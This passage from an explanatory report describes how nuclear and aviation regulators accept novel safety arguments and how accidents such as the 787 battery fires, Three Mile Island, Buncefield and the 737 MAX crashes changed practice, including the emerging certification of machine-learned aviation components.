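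The common safety method would have ruled out the French product as a reference system because it was not yet in service, but the method might not have revealed the shared software. The proposer could have relied on codes of practice instead, and designers were already supposed to look for single points of failure under the European standards in force at the time. Lloyd's Register Rail's successor, Ricardo, told RAIB that its assessors now check more systematically that a company has identified and recorded its assumptions. Staff in the Cambrian control centre now follow each automatic restart with a manual one, and use a separate data logger to check that the limits have reached the central computer.

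## How a regulator accepts a method that no standard covers

A railway that finds neither a code nor a reference system for a hazard has to estimate the risk explicitly. Nuclear and aviation regulators face a similar gap when a company proposes a material, computer or battery that existing standards do not cover. They decide these cases one at a time, judging both the company's evidence and the warrant it proposes.

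### ONR's order of preference

ONR's inspectors assess safety cases against a set of published principles. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), principle ECS.7 sets out what a company should do when codes run out:

1. Follow established codes, which should normally be specific to the nuclear industry for the equipment that matters most to safety.
2. If there are none, derive an approach from similar equipment with comparable safety significance.
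3. If no code applies, use experience, tests or analysis to show that the equipment will do its job as reliably as its importance requires.

This edition is still a consultation draft. It would replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in 2020, which gives each step its own principle (ECS.3, ECS.4 and ECS.5). For the second step, the 2014 edition told companies to borrow from the codes for similar equipment, while the draft mentions only the similar equipment. Under the draft, a company might be able to argue from a proven design that followed no published code, though ONR may just have shortened the sentence.

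Suppose a company wants to replace a corroding steel cooling-water pipe at a nuclear site with a plastic one. ONR warns in the draft that nuclear codes may not exist for non-metallic parts. The company could start from the rules for plastic gas mains, where a leak can also kill people. But gas mains are mostly underground, and this pipe would run through a building where a fire could soften it. Plastic can also stretch slowly under load, or crack with little warning. The company would have to test for these dangers itself and find a way to inspect the pipe for damage.

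The order makes sense because the backing usually gets weaker at each step. A code reflects the experience of many companies, whereas a test programme covers only the dangers that one company thought of. ONR tries to compensate by asking for more scrutiny. Under the 2014 principles, a company without reliability data should examine all the relevant science, review precedents from comparable cases, get an independent assessment of complex items and keep checking for new information.

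ONR also limits the reliability a company may claim. Backup equipment protects against random breakdowns, but a single design mistake can disable every copy at once. In 2014 ONR judged that, even for a simple system, the lowest rate of such shared failures a company could support was one per 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel system it suggested one per 10,000 or one per 1,000. It would consider a lower rate if enough good data accumulated. The corresponding principle in the 2026 draft contains no number.

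### The software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began generating electricity in 1995. Its primary protection system reads sensors around the plant and shuts the reactor down if a reading such as pressure leaves its safe range. Earlier British reactors had used hard-wired circuits for this, but Sizewell B used microprocessors running about 100,000 lines of code. An international standard for nuclear safety software, IEC 880, had existed since 1986, but complying with it did not show how often the software would fail.

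The operator, Nuclear Electric, originally claimed that the system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, wanted an argument with two parts. The operator had to show that the developers had worked to a very high standard, and people outside the development team had to examine the finished product.

In the independent work, analysts used a tool called MALPAS to turn the source code into mathematical expressions, which they compared with the specification. Engineers also checked that the machine code in the memory chips matched the source code, in case the compiler had introduced a mistake. Others fed the system simulated reactor faults and compared its responses with the correct ones.

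Only the last of these activities can directly support a claimed failure probability, and it takes many tests. If a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure, or about 4,600 for 1 in 1,000. If the developers correct a mistake that a test exposes, the testers strictly have to start again, because the program has changed.

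The inspectorate finally allowed a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands, ten times weaker than the original, because it thought the evidence could support no more. Even this figure was partly a judgement, since analysing code can find mistakes but does not produce a probability. The weaker claim was enough partly because the reactor had a second protection system for the more frequent faults, built from magnetic logic without software.

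Much of this one-off solution is now general practice. In its 2026 draft, ONR asks for good production and independent assessment of any safety system that relies on software. It also allows companies to use two different systems when they cannot show that one is reliable enough. In 2009 the inspectorate objected to the control systems of the EPR, the reactor design later chosen for Hinkley Point C, and the designers added a backup that does not use computers. Sizewell B also influenced how engineers write safety cases. Bishop and colleagues based their method partly on their experience assessing its system in the 1980s.

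### One review for several reactors

A one-off approval is expensive, and having every reactor owner argue the same point would be wasteful. The NRC therefore reviews topical reports, each covering a method or component that several plants could use. A fuel supplier, reactor designer or research group submits the report. NRC staff check that it is complete enough to review, send written questions, and then write a safety evaluation in which they state whether the method is acceptable and within what limits.

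The author republishes an approved report together with the evaluation. A plant owner can then cite the report in a licence application and has to show only that the plant falls within the limits. The NRC does not normally review the underlying argument again.

In 2020, for example, the NRC approved a report from the Electric Power Research Institute on TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium particles coated in layers of carbon and ceramic. The evidence came from irradiation tests at Idaho National Laboratory. Several companies developing new reactors want to use this fuel, and each can rely on the approved report if its particles and operating conditions stay within the tested range. These limits matter because they stop a company from applying the warrant where nobody has data.

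### Special conditions, issue papers and equivalent safety

If an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature for which the regulations contain no adequate safety standard, the FAA writes a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that aircraft. The special condition has to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. The FAA normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version, which binds the manufacturer like any other airworthiness rule.

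A special condition leaves open how the manufacturer will prove that it has met the requirement. The manufacturer and the FAA can settle this in an issue paper, which records the question, both positions and the conclusion. For example, a manufacturer might want to show that a windscreen can survive a bird strike by using computer simulation instead of firing dead birds at it. For small aeroplanes, the FAA tells the office handling the project to consider past engineering practice, the quality of the proposal, the company's technical ability, the safety risk and how controversial the method is. The office can also refer the proposal to the FAA's policy staff, so that offices give consistent answers.

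Sometimes a rule does cover the feature, but the design does not literally comply. For example, an emergency exit might be lower than the rule requires but wider. The manufacturer can propose compensating features and offer evidence, such as evacuation trials, that people would get out just as quickly. If the FAA agrees, it makes a finding of equivalent safety and records its reasons in a memorandum.

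These tools let the FAA approve a new technology without waiting for a committee, but they rely heavily on a few people. The manufacturer usually understands the new feature best, and the FAA may have no comparable aircraft to learn from. The public can comment on a special condition but usually has no part in an issue paper, where the FAA and the manufacturer discuss proprietary methods.

### The Boeing 787 battery

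The Boeing 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries. The FAA had written its battery rules for older types, adding requirements for nickel-cadmium batteries in the late 1970s after a series of fires and failures. Lithium-ion cells have their own dangers. They contain a flammable liquid, and an overheating cell can enter thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it.

In October 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the 787. Boeing had to design the batteries to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. It also had to prevent hazardous effects from the heat of a short circuit in the whole battery or a single cell.

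Boeing predicted that a cell would vent (release hot gas and smoke) less than once in 10 million flight hours. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, and that only overcharging could cause a fire. Boeing's evidence included a test in which engineers drove a nail into one cell of a development battery. The cell vented, but its neighbours did not overheat.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 overheated in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The predicted rate implied at most 0.01 such events in that many hours. The chance of two or more was about 1 in 20,000, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong. The FAA grounded the American aircraft on the day of the Takamatsu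 landing, and other authorities followed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and reported in 2014 that a short circuit in one cell had led to thermal runaway, which spread to the other cells. It found that Boeing had not adequately justified its assumption that the damage would stay within one cell. The nail test had not reproduced the battery's conditions in the aircraft. The FAA's engineers, and the Boeing employees who reviewed documents on the FAA's behalf, had missed the problem.

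The FAA had identified the right hazard, since its special conditions mentioned short circuits in individual cells. The mistake was in the warrant Boeing used to show compliance, which let it infer from one mild test that a failure could not spread. A wider group of battery specialists might have challenged that inference.

Boeing's redesign did not depend on knowing why the cell had failed. Boeing added insulation between the cells, narrowed the charging limits and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vents gas outside the aircraft. It now argued that the aircraft would be safe even if a battery failed. In January 2014 a cell vented on another Japan Airlines 787, and the damage stayed inside the enclosure.

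### From a single approval to a standard

The FAA often reuses the text of a special condition when another manufacturer proposes a similar feature, so the first decision becomes a precedent. Later, the agency may put the method into general guidance, or a committee may turn it into a standard. This can happen sooner if the first manufacturer is willing to share the method.

Lithium batteries went through these stages. RTCA published its first standard for them, DO-311, in March 2008, five months after the FAA had issued the special conditions for the 787. The FAA did not require Boeing to meet the new standard retroactively. The 2017 revision, DO-311A, includes a test in which engineers force cells into thermal runaway to see whether the battery contains the effects. The FAA then adopted DO-311A in its own minimum standard for such batteries. Manufacturers can now follow a published test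 instead of assuming how far a failure will spread.

The middle stage is the risky one. A second manufacturer may rely on a precedent without seeing the test results behind it or knowing which assumptions mattered. The FAA reduces this risk by accepting an old method again only if it suits the new aeroplane and its technology. Judging whether it does still requires somebody to know why the method worked the first time.

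### Why machine learning needs a new warrant

Aviation is now trying to build a warrant for machine-learned components. In ordinary aircraft software, an engineer can trace each piece of code to a requirement, and DO-178C depends heavily on this tracing. A neural network, by contrast, consists of many numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit examples, and no one can trace a particular number to a requirement. Reviewing the network's code would reveal little about how it will behave.

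SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee first worked out why existing standards were not enough. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes this gap analysis as a step towards a future means of compliance. The committee is now writing that means of compliance, a document SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

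Without waiting for a standard, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began applying its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, as it reported in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). Machine learning is therefore following much the same route as lithium batteries, except that regulators and industry started work on the general rules before machine-learning systems had much of a service record.

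### What a developer would have to show

For example, a developer might build a camera system that reads the signs beside runways and warns pilots who are about to enter the wrong runway. The developer has to define the system's operational design domain, meaning the airports, weather and lighting in which it will work. It then has to show that the training images represent those conditions and that people labelled the images correctly. After training the network, the developer tests it on images kept out of training and checks that small changes to an image, such as glare, do not change the output.

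EASA calls this part of the work learning assurance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA expects developers to quantify how well a model will perform on data it has not seen. Developers must also show that the model's behaviour is stable across the whole domain, including unusual cases. EASA (2026) adds monitoring after deployment, since cameras and airports change, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

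Under the joint committee's draft, the developer also treats the trained model, the data processing it needs and the hardware or software that runs it as one unit. The wider system's requirements determine how well this unit must perform. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and acceptable levels of error. This is a considerable shift from DO-178C, under which developers look for each mistake and correct it.

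The weak point is inferring behaviour in service from a test score. Christensen and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can prove a model correct over a very large range of inputs. They report that researchers have shown conventional assurance to be compatible with machine learning for some uses, including reading runway signs, up to Level C, where a failure is major but not hazardous or catastrophic. They consider conventional assurance insufficient for anything more critical.

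### What the first edition leaves out

The committee has responded by keeping the first edition narrow:

| Question | First edition of ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|
| Where may developers use it? | In aircraft, with or without a crew, and in air traffic systems |
| Which kind of learning? | Supervised learning, from examples with known answers |
| May the model learn in service? | No |
| How serious may a failure be? | Up to Level C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems |
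| What is left for other documents? | Information security, human factors and reinforcement learning |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The cap on severity protects passengers while engineers gain experience, and it will limit the harm if the committee is wrong. It also means the standard will not help with the uses where a reliable warrant matters most.

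A new collision-avoidance system would need an enormous table listing the best advice for each situation, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it makes mistakes. Christensen and colleagues therefore run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the computer checks these corrections before using the network.

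In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97 per cent of the table's entries. For a simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system, the network and the corrections together took up nearly a thousand times less space than the table. Together they give the right answer for every entry, so the developer does not need to generalise from a sample at those points.

The method needs a complete table of right answers, which exists for this problem but not for reading runway signs in photographs. The check covers only the points in the table, not the positions between them. The full versions of these systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones the researchers compressed. The method seems promising for a narrow class of problems, but it does not justify relying on machine learning in general.

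### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The committee's first ballot at SAE, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened the draft to outsiders in August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target publication date has slipped repeatedly, from 31 December 2025 in an earlier EUROCAE listing, to June 2026 in the committee's slides of August 2025, to 31 December 2026 on the working group's current page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*), which still lists the document as a draft. Reports with worked use cases, supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

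Seven years is not unusually long for aviation; RTCA took 19 to replace DO-178B. But the committee has spent those years on a first edition that covers only the less dangerous uses of one kind of learning, and developers will at first have to apply it without the supporting reports.

EASA published its own proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal is meant to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation, and covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design.

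In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit logical rules, and advanced automation in which the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA is exploring uses that the joint committee has put off. A manufacturer that wants to use a learned component where failure could be catastrophic will still need to make its own case and find a regulator willing to examine it.

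## How accidents and near misses change accepted practice

Committees and regulators usually judge a warrant before it has failed, using the evidence they have at the time. An accident can overturn that judgement, as the Boeing 787 battery fires did. Safety-critical industries have therefore built institutions to find out which reasoning was wrong and to stop other companies from relying on it.

### From a report to a rule

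American aviation has the most developed process for changing practice after accidents and near misses. Somebody reports an event, investigators find out why it happened and recommend a change, the organisation that receives the recommendation responds publicly, and a regulator or committee rewrites a rule or standard.

An airliner crash can't be hidden, but often only the people who made a mistake know about a near miss, and they will keep quiet if they expect punishment. Witnesses in accident investigations may hold back for the same reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, looks for causes and does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board can demand documents and flight recordings. It also lets the manufacturer's engineers take part because they know the aircraft best, although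 they have an interest in the result.

The NTSB cannot change a rule itself. As it told senators in its testimony on the 737 MAX, it neither sets operating standards nor certifies aircraft. This is an advantage, because an agency that had approved an aircraft would be investigating its own decision. The Department of Transportation must by law answer a recommendation within 90 days, and the NTSB publishes its assessment of the answer. The NTSB also assesses how Congress responds. In comments on a bill about collision-avoidance systems, it identified the provisions that did not fully carry out its 2026 recommendations, including one that called only for a study of whether collision warnings could work at lower altitudes.

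### Reporting without punishment

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

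The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the author, add many of the reports to a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA will not normally fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

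NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust the scheme. Its alerts have led airports and the FAA to correct hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings, but nobody can count the crashes this prevented. The reports also cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and have more reason to report violations that might lose them their licence.

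NASA's promise does little for an employee who fears retaliation at work. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation into aviation oversight found that people who reported safety violations often faced retaliation. According to FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*, an expert panel recommended after the 737 MAX crashes that Boeing create a process for investigating safety concerns that was independent enough for employees to trust.

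### Three Mile Island and peer review

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling because of a misleading water-level reading, and about half the core melted.

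The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged his company to warn its customers. The warning had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened.

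A presidential commission reported on Three Mile Island in October 1979, and in December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that such warnings would reach every plant. By November 1980 the NRC had issued a consolidated list of new requirements. Plants had to show operators the valve's actual position, put a technical adviser on each shift, and improve training and emergency procedures. The old licensing reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks because reviewers assumed that a plant able to cope with the worst break could also cope with smaller ones. The accident showed that a small leak could be more dangerous if it confused the operators.

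INPO sends a team to each American nuclear plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public from checking them. It does share the grades with the chief executives of its member companies, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants are badly run.

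In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry consortia as key to improving safety in both nuclear power and aviation. The shutdown figures are consistent with that, but they don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC was also tightening its requirements and owners lose money whenever a reactor stops.

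Peer review can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the corrosion in time.

### Do voluntary schemes need a regulator behind them?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant or fine its owner. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO's influence depended partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). His best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but peer pressure alone had not brought enough improvement. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO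 then complained to the owner's board about the company's management, and the company soon replaced its leaders.

Nuclear companies also have unusually strong reasons to care about each other's mistakes. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, American law requires every reactor owner to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account. Another serious accident could also turn the public against all nuclear plants, including the well-run ones.

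The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked such backing. American manufacturers adopted it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, but for years it had no outside inspections or real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with similar companies outside the programme and found that members were reducing their toxic emissions no faster, and perhaps more slowly. They studied emissions rather than major accidents, and companies with poor records may have had more reason to join. Still, the study is good evidence that joining a voluntary scheme doesn't by itself make a company improve.

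### Texas City and Buncefield

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people in or near temporary office trailers and injured 180 others. The people in the trailers were contractors who did not need to be so close to the unit. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, already had a recommended practice for siting buildings in process plants. But that practice let companies set their own risk criteria and gave no minimum distance for trailers.

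The US Chemical Safety Board, like the NTSB, investigates but does not regulate. In October 2005, before finishing its investigation, it urged API to write new guidance on trailers, and API published Recommended Practice 753 in June 2007. The practice divides the area around a hazardous unit into zones and keeps light wooden trailers out of the nearest one. API cannot compel a refinery to follow it, but OSHA can cite a company for ignoring recognised good practice.

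The Buncefield fire began on 11 December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a tank at a fuel depot north of London. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow could not work because staff had not fitted the padlock that held its lever in position. Vapour spread beyond the site and exploded, injuring 43 people. The explosion was far more violent than experts had expected, and it disproved the assumption behind most safety assessments for such depots that a burning pool of fuel was the worst credible accident.

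A joint task group of regulators and companies issued its first standards in July 2007, and a successor group published fuller ones in December 2009. The standards require large petrol tanks at the depots they cover to have automatic overfill protection that is independent of the ordinary gauge and meets the process industry's version of IEC 61508. HSE treats these standards as relevant good practice, so British depots had to upgrade without a new law from Parliament.

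HSE can prosecute as well as investigate, and five companies were convicted or pleaded guilty in 2010. The authorities held back their full account of the causes until 2011 to avoid prejudicing the trial. They warned other sites about the switch, the most urgent lesson, in 2006, but other companies waited more than five years for the details of how managers had let the equipment deteriorate. Aviation avoids much of this delay by separating investigation from punishment.

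### The 737 MAX and the assumption about pilots

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft carried software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle, and on both flights that sensor gave a false high reading.

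Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classed this failure as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determined how much protection the design needed. FAA guidance doesn't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

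The "major" rating rested on the principle that engineers may treat a fault's effects as limited if a trained crew can promptly recognise the fault and correct it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing assumed that the crew would notice the stabiliser moving and immediately correct it with the trim switches on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the stabiliser's electric motor. These assumptions were the same for all Boeing models and agreed with FAA regulations and guidance.

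### Where the four seconds came from

The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that manufacturers commonly allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so Boeing could calculate how far it would move before the pilot intervened:

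*0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees*

Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome a movement of about one degree.

The FAA had written these times for test flights. A test pilot who knows that an engineer is about to cause a fault could react at once, so under the guidance the pilot waits a few seconds to make the test more realistic. Manufacturers then used the same figure as a design assumption, treating it as the longest a fault would last before an airline pilot corrected it. The guidance gave no good reason to think that airline pilots would act that quickly.

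JATR traced the three-second reaction time back to FAA guidance on autopilots from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It found no studies that supported the figures and several that contradicted them. In FAA experiments, private pilots sometimes took many minutes to notice and respond to a malfunction. Airline pilots in a NASA study took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Yet the FAA had in effect accepted the warrant, because it required a manufacturer to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second.

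### What the simulator left out

Boeing tested its assumption in a flight simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and pilots had to respond. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings a failed sensor would produce. In the accidents, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the crew got alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

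Boeing also changed MCAS during development so that it worked at low speeds. JATR said this turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. Pilots repeated the simulator evaluation in 2016, and Boeing kept the "major" rating.

On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to correct this with the trim switches about three seconds after the movement stopped, or about 12 seconds after it began, and he only partly reversed it. He may have been holding the nose up with the control column until then, but Boeing had assumed that a pilot would quickly use the trim switches to relieve that force. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS acted again. The crew then appears to have turned off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling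 hard on the column. The motor was apparently back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes but did not turn off the motor. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, turned off the motor after several MCAS activations and landed safely. The captain of that flight told an engineer about some of the warnings, but Indonesian investigators found that the maintenance log did not mention the shaking column or the use of the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The next crew therefore took off without knowing that turning off the motor had worked.

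### Why the FAA did not catch the mistake

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a modified version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. Its review covered the changes and the parts they affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as before, so nobody had to reconsider them, even though a false reading could now move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) recommended that reviewers also examine any unchanged part that could affect a new one.

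The FAA had also delegated many approvals to Boeing employees, and JATR heard that some of them had faced undue pressure. Few people at the FAA could see how the whole of MCAS worked, because information about it reached separate groups in fragments. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the FAA's training specialists could not judge what pilots needed to know. JATR thought the FAA would probably have required an issue paper on this unusual use of the stabiliser if its engineers had known the details.

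According to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, a special committee found the FAA's certification process effective, although it thought some of the assumptions were outdated. JATR also acknowledged that American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. But this record was weak evidence for the four-second assumption, because earlier airliners had seldom combined a repeatedly moving stabiliser with several conflicting alarms.

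There had also been specific warnings. In 1996 an FAA team reported that secondary alarms could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no satisfactory way to assess how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design. French investigators reached a similar conclusion about alarms after an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

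### What changed after the crashes

The FAA issued an emergency directive within nine days of the Lion Air crash, but it mainly instructed pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which still relied on the assumption that had just failed. A month later, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded it three days after the Ethiopian crash.

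Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to act only once each time that angle rose too high, and never to move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not overcome it. The FAA approved the redesign and new simulator training in November 2020. The FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The changes made the aircraft depend less on a quick response from the pilots.

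The wider assumption has been harder to replace. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of all large airliners, not just Boeing, to consider every alarm that might accompany a fault, and the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. An advisory committee later made similar proposals, including tests with several failures at once and with crews whose skill matched what airlines could expect. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate existing regulations, policies and industry standards, which committed it to very little.

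Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* reports that the Act required manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems and the FAA to strengthen its oversight of delegated approvals. The Act also bars the FAA from certifying a large airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, based on tests or other technical evidence. This bar takes effect only after an expert review and new FAA regulations.

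Manufacturers accepted much of the criticism. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), recommended that industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times with representative pilots. It also concluded that existing guidance already dealt with many of the investigators' other recommendations. A later GAMA paper, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, noted that guidance still lacked detailed criteria for choosing those pilots. Without such criteria, a test might use unusually experienced pilots, which could repeat the original mistake.

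In August 2024 the FAA changed its general rules on safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, had urged it to hurry, complaining that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance". The new rules deal mainly with hidden failures and inconsistent requirements, though the accompanying guidance also covers how manufacturers should justify their assumptions. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) states that the rule addresses four NTSB recommendations, two from 1999, one from 2002 and one from 2014. Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) traced them to three accident investigations, all older than the MAX crashes. Faster rulemaking might not have prevented those crashes, however, since European regulators had adopted some of the same changes in 2003 and still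 accepted the aircraft.

On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the first airliner to meet the full requirements of the 2020 Act (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The approval triggered deadlines for the rest of the 737 family. Newly certificated 737s must have better protection against false angle readings from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Pilots must also have a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings, which would have removed one of the distractions in the accidents.

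### How long the changes took

The delays depended largely on what had to change:

| Accident | Change | Time after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Industry founds INPO, December 1979 | 9 months |
| | NRC consolidates its new requirements, November 1980 | 20 months |
| Texas City, March 2005 | API publishes its practice on portable buildings, June 2007 | 27 months |
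| Buncefield, December 2005 | Task group issues first standards, July 2007 | 19 months |
| | Successor group publishes fuller standards, December 2009 | 4 years |
| Lion Air, October 2018 | FAA approves the redesigned MAX, November 2020 | 25 months |
| | Deadline for further changes to existing MAX aircraft, October 2029 | 11 years |

An organisation could act within about two years when it knew what had gone wrong and had a specific remedy. The nuclear industry moved fastest, probably because its survival was at stake. Boeing could not deliver MAX aircraft until the FAA lifted the grounding, so it had a strong incentive to finish the redesign. Nobody faced comparable pressure to find out how long pilots take to respond, although every manufacturer relies on some assumption about it.

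### Rare accidents and missed warnings

JATR put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. As an industry gets safer, it has fewer accidents to learn from, and a mistaken assumption can survive for decades if few flights test it. Near misses are more common and can teach some of the same lessons, but only if people recognise what they mean.

Warnings preceded all four of these accidents. Besides the events at Davis-Besse and on the earlier Lion Air flight, there had been eight serious releases from the same vent stack at Texas City, and the gauge at Buncefield had stuck 14 times in just over three months. These warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, because plants and airlines record many faults that never lead to a disaster. In November 2018, for example, two American pilots reported to NASA that the nose of a MAX had dropped unexpectedly.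 Both had the autopilot on, and MCAS does not operate in that mode, so the cause was probably something else. If an analyst treated every such report as a sign of imminent disaster, the people who had to act would soon stop listening. The stuck gauge is harder to excuse, because staff knew that it kept failing and that an overflow would be dangerous.

Industries also tend to draw lessons too narrowly from the last accident. API's practice on portable buildings did not cover tents, so these needed a separate document in 2014. Britain's overfill standards did not bind depots elsewhere, and American regulations did not require the kind of independent overfill protection that Britain had been introducing since 2007. In October 2009 a petrol tank overflowed near San Juan in Puerto Rico and caused another huge vapour explosion.

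## How operating history supports numerical claims, and where it runs out

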